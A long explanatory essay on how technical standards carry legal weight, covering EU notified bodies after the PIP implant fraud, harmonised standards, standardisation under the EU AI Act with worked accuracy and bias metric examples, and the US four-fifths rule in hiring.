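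PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. French authorities found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, about 30,000 of them in France.

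Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

The Court answered in February 2017, in case C-219/15. According to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, it held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) notes, but left it to national law to decide whether patients can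 claim damages from them. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, an appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

PIP did deceive TÜV, as TÜV has always maintained, and a determined fraudster can defeat many kinds of inspection, but this fraud was not especially hard to detect. Any of the three checks that the Court found optional could have revealed the silicone. The directive required an audit of the system for making safe implants instead of checks on the implants themselves, and the audit worked only if the company's records were honest.

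Under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU passed in 2017 and has applied since 2021, notified bodies must now audit these manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. The regulation also tightened the requirements for becoming a notified body.

### Private documents with public effects

A toy's legality can depend on a standard written by a private association, so it matters whether that standard is itself law. The Court of Justice first answered this question in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), a case about a youth centre in Dublin. The builder had laid crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court needed to know how to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, and whether an EU court had the power to interpret it.

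In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, because the Commission orders the standard, supervises its drafting and decides whether to publish the reference to it. The Court also limited the effect of the presumption. Meeting the standard lets a product onto the market, but a supplier can still lose in court if the goods are not of the quality that the contract requires.

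If standards are part of the law, people ought to be able to read them, but CEN's members sell them. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, including the one for measuring nitrosamines. The Commission refused because of copyright, and the General Court agreed with it in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions (C-588/21 P), holding that an overriding public interest required the Commission to release the documents.

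The ruling did not make the standards free for everyone to copy. *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*, by Fortuna, reports that CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical goods, stressed that they keep their copyright. Michael Veale, a law professor at University College London, told Fortuna that a full set of the standards for one law can cost hundreds of euros. Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University expected the ruling to affect how CEN and CENELEC fund their work, since sales provide part of their income. If nobody buys the standards, the money has to come from taxpayers or from the companies that sit on the committees, and more company money would make another problem worse.

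### Whether the bargain is a good one

The best evidence for the system is how often CEN updates its standards. Between July 1998 and September 2005 it amended EN 71-1 eleven times, according to the European Commission. The legislature has replaced the toy directive twice since 1988. No parliament could have updated the rules for magnets, scooters and dart guns as often as CEN did, and few legislators would have the technical knowledge to do it, such as how hard a four-year-old can pull.

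The second advantage is a single market. Most European toy manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and with a published test they can find out what they have to do without a lawyer. When Germany lost its case, Toy Industries of Europe welcomed the result in *Same Rules Required for German Market Says ECJ*. The trade association had an obvious interest in it, but manufacturers do avoid making two versions of a toy. When the European Commission let Germany keep its stricter nitrosamine limits, it expected companies to meet them everywhere, as they had done before. Children in other countries therefore benefited from the German limits too.

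Critics object mainly to the role of private organisations. Gornet and Maxwell observe that these organisations run the whole chain, from drafting standards to checking products, while public institutions only approve and supervise. Industry is the largest group of participants in ISO, the international standards body, and almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO. Industry's engineers know most about how toys break, but they work for companies that pay for every extra test. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a requirement is weak for technical or commercial reasons. CEN had a technical reason for its higher arsenic limit, but few parents could have found out what it was.

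Correcting a standard also depends on governments, because a parent whose child has been injured can complain to a national authority but cannot lodge a formal objection. Since the presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts a standard, the evidence tends to consist of accidents, such as the death of a child in Spain's case and an injury to a child in Germany's.

Defenders and critics disagree less about toys than about which questions are technical. Chemists can decide how to measure the lead in a flake of paint, but deciding how much of a child's tolerable intake to allot to toys means deciding how much risk to accept. In 2009 the EU stopped leaving any part of that decision to CEN. The legislature now sets the limits for heavy metals itself, and CEN decides only how laboratories should measure them. This made the limits more legitimate but slower to change. The food safety authority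 published its finding on lead in 2010, and the stricter limits took effect in 2018. The European Parliament and Council have tried to shorten such delays in the new regulation by letting the Commission revise the limits as the science changes.

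## The EU AI Act: technical standards for high-risk systems and fundamental rights

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies the methods of toy and medical device law to software used in decisions about people. From December 2027, companies will put the CE marking on software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps officials decide asylum claims. The marking will mean that the software meets requirements intended to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial. A laboratory can check in seconds whether a doll's eye fits into a cylinder, but it has no instrument that measures whether software respects a right. A standards committee has therefore had to work out what companies should measure instead, and how many of the choices to leave to them.

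### The structure of the Act

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as large language models, according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts it. Its parts apply from different dates:

| Part of the Act | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scoring people by their social behaviour | February 2025 |
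| General-purpose models | Large language models | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems: listed uses | Screening job applicants, deciding on welfare benefits | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems: AI in regulated products | Software in a medical device | August 2028 |

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and public benefits, policing, and migration. A company may sell a high-risk system if the system meets the Act's essential requirements. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, check its data, keep documents and logs, and give clear information to deployers, the organisations that use the system. It must also make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy,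 robustness and cybersecurity. As with toys, a system that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform.

The AI Act requires less outside checking than the toy rules do. A toy manufacturer who departs from the cited standards needs a notified body to examine the toy. Under the AI Act, this applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. For all other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment alone, whether or not it follows a standard. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, adds that a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk. Outside biometrics, the standards are therefore less compulsory in practice than those for toys, and a provider can use something else in their place without outside review before the product goes on sale.

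### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI, in June 2021. On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support it. The Commission lists ten areas for these standards, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and a later one in August. According to the European Commission, about a dozen of its officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable because its idea of "risk" and its aims differed from the Act's, so JTC 21 could not simply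 adopt it.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a trade union or a disability group could point out a fault in a draft and the Commission could still give that version legal effect before the fault was fixed.

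The legislature also postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, and the Council approved the postponement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, only about five weeks earlier, on 29 June 2026 (European Union, 2026). The regulation delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Without the delay, providers would have had to comply before they had any cited standard to follow. But people who apply for jobs or benefits must now wait longer for the Act's protection because a committee was late in producing the standards.

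CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft standard on bias opened for public comment the same month. The committee was still working on the rest in early December, although CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards ready by the end of the year.

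### What a quality management standard can show about harm

EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider (the company that makes the AI system), particularly for its procedures and records. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, requires the provider to identify the legal requirements that apply, write a strategy for meeting them, and assign responsibilities. The provider must also keep documents that auditors can use, monitor its systems after sale, and investigate when something goes wrong.

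The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, the word also covers what customers expect. The committee deliberately tied "risk" to the law as well, defining it as the probability and severity of harm to people, including interference with their rights. The severity of a risk to rights depends on factors such as how many people it affects, whether they include children, and whether anyone can undo the harm. According to a note, severity need not be a number. This approach is closer to how a lawyer thinks about harm than most of the benchmarks in the first section are.

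But the definition of quality is circular as a measure of harm. A system has quality if it meets the law, and the law requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a standard on company procedures does not specify. An annex to the draft lists the provisions for which the standard would give a presumption of conformity, and nearly all of them are parts of Article 17, on quality management. The others concern documentation and monitoring after sale. The list omits the articles on data, human oversight and accuracy, and its entry on risk management applies only if the provider's risk management already complies with the Act. A company could therefore follow the standard fully and gain no presumption that its product is accurate or unbiased.

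The draft contains good advice on consulting the people a system may affect, starting before design begins. The advice is optional because it appears in an informative annex, and the presumption of conformity depends only on the binding clauses.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in drafting the standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". This is plausible where the harm comes from carelessness. If a programming error makes a recruitment tool reject everyone with a foreign diploma, a provider that records complaints and looks for their causes will probably discover the error sooner than one that doesn't. The standard helps less against a provider that knows about the harm and considers it acceptable, or one that keeps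 false records, as PIP did with its breast implants.

It would be fairer to describe EN 18286 as the intended framework for the other standards than to say, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) does, that "this standard changes everything". The standards on bias, accuracy and risk address harm more directly and are harder to write.

### Four choices inside "appropriate level of accuracy"

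Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level, and the metric used, in the instructions for use. To test for it, somebody has to choose the metric, how to balance conflicting metrics, the test data and an acceptance threshold. JTC 21 is preparing a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, meant to supply test methods.

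A made-up example shows how much depends on these choices. A welfare office wants software to find fraudulent claims, and it suspends payments on every claim that the software flags. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent. The office compares two tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 60 | 95 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 5 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 10 | 45 |
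| Accuracy (share of all claims judged correctly) | 95% | 95% |
| Precision (share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) | 86% | 68% |
| Recall (share of fraudulent claims caught) | 60% | 95% |

The two tools are equally accurate, with 50 mistakes each. With Tool A, the office pays 40 claims that it should have refused, which costs taxpayers money. Tool B wrongly flags 45 honest people, who lose their income until they can prove that they did nothing wrong. Accuracy does not measure this difference. Even a tool that never flagged anybody would be 90 per cent accurate.

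The office could look at precision and recall instead, but the two metrics favour different tools. It then has to decide how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. If wrongly suspending an honest person's payments is *w* times as bad as missing one fraudulent claim, the cost of each tool's mistakes is:

- Tool A: 40 + 10*w*
- Tool B: 5 + 45*w*

The costs are equal when *w* is 1. Tool A is the better choice for anyone who thinks it worse to cut off an honest claimant than to miss a fraud. Engineers often avoid deciding which error is worse by using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Tool B scores higher on F1, by 0.79 to 0.71. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight by convention, and nobody at the welfare office has decided that the state should treat its claimants this way. That judgement is lost, and the loss is easy to miss because the weighting is built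 into the formula.

The test data can change the result even when the software stays the same. Fraud is rare, so a developer might build a test set with 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims to get enough examples of fraud. If each tool catches the same proportion of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags the same proportion of honest ones as before, Tool B still scores 95 per cent, but Tool A falls to 79 per cent. A buyer who saw only these figures would think Tool A was much worse.

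Measured accuracy also depends on who is in the test data. Suppose that 200 of the original 1,000 claimants are recent immigrants and that 30 of Tool B's 50 mistakes concern them. Its accuracy is then 85 per cent for immigrants and 97.5 per cent for everyone else. If the developer tests it on 50 immigrants and 950 other people, the overall figure rises to about 97 per cent because the test includes fewer of the people for whom the tool works badly. Article 10 of the Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, which would rule out the worst cases, but this is another open term that somebody has to interpret.

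The remaining decision is where to set the acceptance threshold. At 95 per cent accuracy, Tool B would wrongly flag 90,000 honest people a year in a country with two million annual claims. "Appropriate" could mean at least as good as the staff who do the job now, as good as the best product on the market, or good enough given what happens to people when the system is wrong. On the last reading, the threshold depends on how the deployer uses the system. If an official checked each flagged claim before stopping any money, Tool B might be the better choice, since most of its mistakes would only delay payments. But testing the software alone could not establish whether the official checks properly.

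A standard could improve testing without setting a numerical threshold, by requiring providers to report false positives and false negatives separately, describe whom they tested the system on, and give results for each group. No single acceptance threshold would suit fraud detection, exam marking and border control. A bad technical result also doesn't always indicate a harm that the law can act on. For example, a tool might fail a robustness test because it misjudges deliberately garbled claims of a kind that no claimant ever submits.

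### The draft standard on bias

The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, acknowledges that its metrics conflict. Napolitano illustrates this with a tool that screens CVs from 100 people in blue shoes and 100 in red shoes. Fifty of the blue-shoe candidates are qualified but only 20 of the red-shoe candidates are, a difference perhaps caused by past discrimination. The tool could recommend the same number from each group, say 30, but then at least ten of the recommended red-shoe candidates would be unqualified. Or it could recommend 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, which is 40 with blue shoes and 16 with red. It could also recommend unqualified people at the same rate in both groups, or make recommendations that are equally reliable for both. When the groups differ in this way, a tool that makes mistakes cannot meet all of these criteria at once.

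JTC 21 leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. As Napolitano describes the draft, the provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter, such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. It then chooses a metric for each risk, justifies the choice, and sets its error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

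Setting tolerances in advance improves on the practice, described in the first section, of running a test and only then trying to interpret the result. Starting from the Charter's list of protected grounds also makes a provider less likely to leave one out, such as disability. But the company that wants to sell the product still decides how much bias is tolerable. The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore show that its tool scores men and women equally and never find out that recruiters override the tool mainly when it recommends women.

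A recent case shows what a provider's justification might look like. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, Facebook's algorithm showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to an audience that was 93 per cent women, and one for mechanics to an audience that was 6 per cent women. The equality bodies of the Netherlands and France both found this discriminatory in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that the system finds the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Both bodies rejected this argument, although it is a coherent reason for choosing a metric. Under the draft, a provider could give such a reason in its bias profile, and no one outside the company would have a chance to dispute it unless an authority asked to see the profile.

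Napolitano mainly objects that the public will not see these profiles, because they stay between the provider and the authorities. Someone rejected by a tool has some rights to an explanation afterwards, but no right to learn in advance which kind of fairness the provider chose or how much error it accepts. The Facebook findings came from an investigation by a campaign group.

### Should a standards committee make these choices?

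Gornet and Maxwell argue that decisions about fundamental rights require political judgement and should not be left to technical standards. In the welfare example, moving from Tool A to Tool B catches 35 more fraudulent claims and cuts off 35 more honest people. A statistician can establish both numbers, but has no special authority to say whether the trade-off is acceptable. Under the Charter, a government may limit most rights only if a law provides for it and the limit is necessary and proportionate. Judges therefore ask what the measure is for, whether a milder one would do, and how it affects the person in front of them, none of which they can learn from a score fixed in advance.

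Toy standards also involve political choices, as the dispute over heavy metals showed, but everyone in that dispute agreed that the harm was poisoning. With discrimination, people disagree about what the harm is, and the choice between metrics is part of that disagreement.

The European Ombudsman makes a similar point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president. The letter notes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

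Defenders of the system have three main replies. The first is that JTC 21 mostly writes process standards, which specify how a provider should reach and record a decision, but not what to decide. That description fits EN 18286 and the draft on bias, and such standards avoid having a private committee decide for all of Europe how much discrimination is tolerable. But the judgement then passes to the provider, which has even less public authority than the committee and a direct interest in the answer. In Kaplow's terms, such a technical standard leaves most of the legal standard's content open, and the provider is the first to fill it in.

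Process standards also fit awkwardly with the European Commission's criteria for reviewing harmonised standards. Under these criteria, a standard should contain reproducible tests and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its requirements should concern the product and its properties, not the company's competence or resources. The criteria suit products such as toys, but EN 18286 is almost entirely about the company. The Commission cited it anyway, which was sensible, since Article 17 requires a quality management system. For bias, the criteria push standards towards the kind of fixed test that Gornet and Maxwell fear. A draft that lets providers choose their own metric avoids this, but it may fail the review for leaving too much room for choice.

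The second reply relies on that review. Elected politicians oversee the Commission, and it checks every standard against the Act before citing it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers without a vote. If a standard turns out to be inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it or write its own "common specifications", although it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. It also said it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies with the law. So the strength of this safeguard depends on whether the Commission regards a choice like the one between Tool A and Tool B as technical. Under the same criteria, drafters are to avoid interpreting legal requirements, but nobody can write a test for "appropriate" accuracy without interpreting that term.

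The third reply relies on the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess, before first use, whom a system will affect, how it might harm them, and how the deployer will respond if it does. The welfare office would have to make one. This is the best of the three replies because the deployer knows facts that testing the software cannot reveal, such as whether an official checks the flagged claims. But the duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer that buys a recruitment tool has no such duty. And by the time a deployer makes its assessment, the provider has already chosen the metric and the data.

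The presumption of conformity is also limited to the AI Act, so people affected by a tool that meets every standard can still win a discrimination case against the company under equality law. But they need enough information to bring a case, and the bias profile that would help them is not public.

On balance, Gornet and Maxwell are right that the weighing of rights does not belong in a standards committee, but their objection applies to only some of the committee's work. Experts can reasonably decide how to measure false accusations and how large a test sample must be. The legislature or the ministry responsible for welfare should set the relative weight of a false accusation and a missed fraud (*w* in the example), just as the EU legislature took over the limits for heavy metals in toys. Either could do so without waiting for JTC 21. But Annex III covers so many uses that no parliament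 could set such a weight for each, and private uses such as recruitment have no obvious ministry to set one.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

People may want to know who sits on a committee that makes some of these choices. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the public could not find out who sits on JTC 21. It alleged that large technology companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

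The European Commission replied that it could not supply the affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. A March 2025 questionnaire within the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

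This is only weak evidence against the charge of domination. The answers came from the experts themselves, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about. A head count is also a poor measure of who has the time to write the drafts. Still, the committee is more open than the complaint might suggest. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays these organisations to take part in standardisation, and it gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work in all fields.

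The Commission also disagreed with the complainant about the law. It argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, observed that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to the minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could do to make the standards bodies more open. The Commission's reading of the judgment is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to read a standard only after its content is settled. Until then, outsiders depend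 on the public enquiry, and under the October 2025 measures their comments may not be considered until the next version.

On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration in case 1974/2025/MIK, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it subjects their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent.

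The finding about review calls for some caution because by then the Commission had cited only one standard for the AI Act, on company procedures, and had not yet had to approve a bias metric or an accuracy threshold. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not control CEN and CENELEC. However, it has proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish their experts' affiliations and minutes.

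## Hiring discrimination and the four-fifths rule

In 1978, American federal agencies set a number for how large a gap between groups is tolerable in hiring, whereas the draft EU standard on bias lets each company decide. If an employer selects one sex or racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally take this as evidence that its hiring process works against that group. They meant this "four-fifths rule" to help them decide which employers to investigate. Computer scientists later made it a test of whether an algorithm is fair, and New York City based an auditing law on the same ratio. The federal government is now moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule.

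### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended this to requirements that look neutral. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both kept out Black applicants disproportionately. The Court held that such requirements broke the law even if the company had not intended to discriminate. American lawyers call this kind of discrimination "disparate impact", and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

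A case has up to three steps. Suppose that a delivery company hires only people who can lift 30 kilograms:

1. **Disparity.** A rejected applicant shows that the requirement shuts out a protected group disproportionately. For example, 80 per cent of men pass the lifting test and 40 per cent of women.
2. **Business necessity.** The company can defend the requirement by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because its drivers lift 30-kilogram parcels every day.
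3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the company's needs and shut out fewer women, such as giving drivers trolleys, if the company refuses to adopt it.

The same disparity can be legal or illegal, depending on the job. The company may go on hiring women at half the rate of men if the parcels really weigh 30 kilograms and drivers have to carry them up stairs, but the same requirement is illegal if the heaviest parcel weighs five kilograms. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, add that an employer who proves necessity generally wins, and that very few applicants succeed at the third step.

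### A rule of thumb for busy investigators

The four-fifths rule concerns only the first step. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. By one account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out, so they added a simple ratio to check first. Some drafters wanted a threshold of 70 per cent and others 90, so they settled on 80.

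Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC enforces Title VII and was then facing an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. The Guidelines required an employer whose hiring test had an adverse impact to carry out a validation study, which was technical and costly, to show that the test related to the job. An employer whose ratio was above four-fifths generally did not need one.

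This was a reasonable use of a crude number. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule that is easy to apply suits a question that comes up 80,000 times a year, and applicants whom the agencies overlooked could still sue. The agencies also wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition", that smaller gaps could count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and that larger gaps might not if the sample was small.

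Courts have mostly treated the four-fifths rule as a guideline. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that applicants can win with a ratio above four-fifths and lose with one below it. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court found that Black police officers had shown disparate impact, the first step in their case, although nearly all officers of both races had passed the drug test they were challenging. If 99 per cent of one group pass a test and 97 per cent of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98, but the second group fails three times as often.

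### Working out the ratio

The calculation takes one line:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Three invented employers show what the result can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.67 | Fails |
| Large firm | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,100 of 10,000 (41%) | 0.82 | Passes |
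| Firm with incomplete records | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 | Passes |

The small firm had five jobs to fill from six men and six women, so the closest it could get to an equal split was three to two, which fails the rule. A firm that drew names from a hat would therefore fail every time. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated a disadvantage for men.

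At the large firm, the gap of nine percentage points is almost 13 times its standard error, the typical size of random variation in such a difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A gap of about twice the standard error is enough to pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Yet the firm rejected 900 more women than men and still passed the four-fifths rule. Courts therefore tend to prefer significance tests, but with enough applicants even a trivial difference becomes significant, and with few applicants a serious one may not. For this reason, according to Raghavan and Kim, courts consider both the size of a gap and its significance.

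The third firm does not know the sex of another 40 applicants, so it left them out. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of hiring audits in New York, work out how much such gaps could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belong to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

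The selection rate for women at this firm could be anywhere from 32 per cent (45/140) to 61 per cent (85/140). Dividing by the men's rate of 50 per cent gives a ratio between 0.64 and 1.21, so the firm might be failing the rule or favouring women. These extremes are unlikely, but a less extreme case could also change the result. If the firm rejected all 40 and 28 of them were women, the ratio would fall to 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

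The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75. Another firm hires 90 per cent of white applicants and 73 per cent of Black applicants and passes with 0.81, although the gap affects 17 in every hundred Black applicants, compared with one in every two hundred at the first firm.

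### From a rule of thumb to a software metric

In 2015 Feldman and colleagues, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, gave computer scientists a formal version of the rule. By their definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if

Pr(YES | minority group) ÷ Pr(YES | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where YES is a favourable decision, such as a job offer. Developers have since built the metric into popular software toolkits for checking whether algorithms are fair. Watkins and Chen object that it gives the name of a whole body of law to one fraction from the first step. The formula contains nothing about the job, so the delivery company gets the same score of 0.5 whether its parcels weigh 30 kilograms or five. This is a loss of judgement in its plainest form, because the second and third steps, at which somebody has to justify the requirement, have disappeared.

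Even as a version of the first step, the formula departs from the Guidelines, because it always divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the Guidelines divide by the highest group's rate. Title VII also protects men, but if men are the majority and a tool selects 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the metric is 1.5 and the disparity would not be flagged. The ratio under the Guidelines is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

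The metric is also calculated from a given dataset, although lawyers often argue about whom to compare. Watkins and Chen give the example of firefighters in Brooklyn. The share of women among them might look low or normal depending on whether it is compared with Brooklyn, where they work, or all of New York City, where the fire department recruits. Software companies now use the ratio for lending, housing and criminal justice too, but the American regulations on fair lending do not mention it.

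### When the check becomes a target

Courts apply a statistical test to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants, to determine whether the employer's practice needs a justification. Raghavan and Kim explain that a developer who uses the same test to build a model is using it differently, as a constraint on training. Developers normally search for the model that makes the most accurate predictions, but under this constraint they search for the most accurate one whose ratio does not fall below 0.8. In practice, companies that sell hiring software often test a finished model, remove the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes.

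A model that picks applicants at random will pass the four-fifths test, given enough applicants, because the ratio depends only on who gets selected and not on whether they can do the job. A worse case is a model that is good at identifying capable men but chooses among women almost at random. If it selects both at the same rate, the ratio is 1, but the model rejects many of the best women in favor of weaker ones. Psychologists call such a difference in accuracy between groups "differential validity", and nobody can detect it from selection rates.

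The developer also chooses the test data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the developer adds nine well-qualified women to the test data and the tool selects all of them, the women's rate rises to 44 of 109 and the ratio to 0.81, enough to pass. Employers who buy the tool will still get the old results, because the tool itself has not changed. An honest developer faces a milder version of this problem, because a tool that passes when tested with applicants from New York may fail with applicants from Atlanta.

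Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. A developer worried about the rule can recommend a cut-off at which the ratio looks good, even though men fill most of the places at the top of the ranking. If recruiters work down from the top, the test has measured selection at a cut-off they don't use. Newer tools that summarise CVs in words have no selection rate, so developers may turn to bias benchmarks for language models, which are even further from a hiring decision.

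The legal consequences are more serious than these technical faults. Agencies used the four-fifths threshold to decide where to begin inquiries, but it can also help a company avoid them. If the model passes the test that a court is likely to use, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove a disparity, in which case the employer never has to show that the tool is related to the job.

Raghavan and Kim do not conclude that developers should ignore selection rates. Equally accurate models can differ widely in how many women or Black applicants they select, and the ratio gives companies a reason to look for models with smaller gaps. The ratio can also expose bias that measures of accuracy miss. If managers used to give women unfairly low performance reviews, a model that predicts those reviews will look accurate for both sexes, while the gap in selection rates will still show. However, developers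 have outcomes for the people in their training data, which a court can never have for applicants the employer rejected, and testing only the ratio ignores that information. It makes more sense to use both kinds of measure, since each can reveal faults that the other misses.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made measuring the ratio a legal duty. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

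The auditor must compute a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

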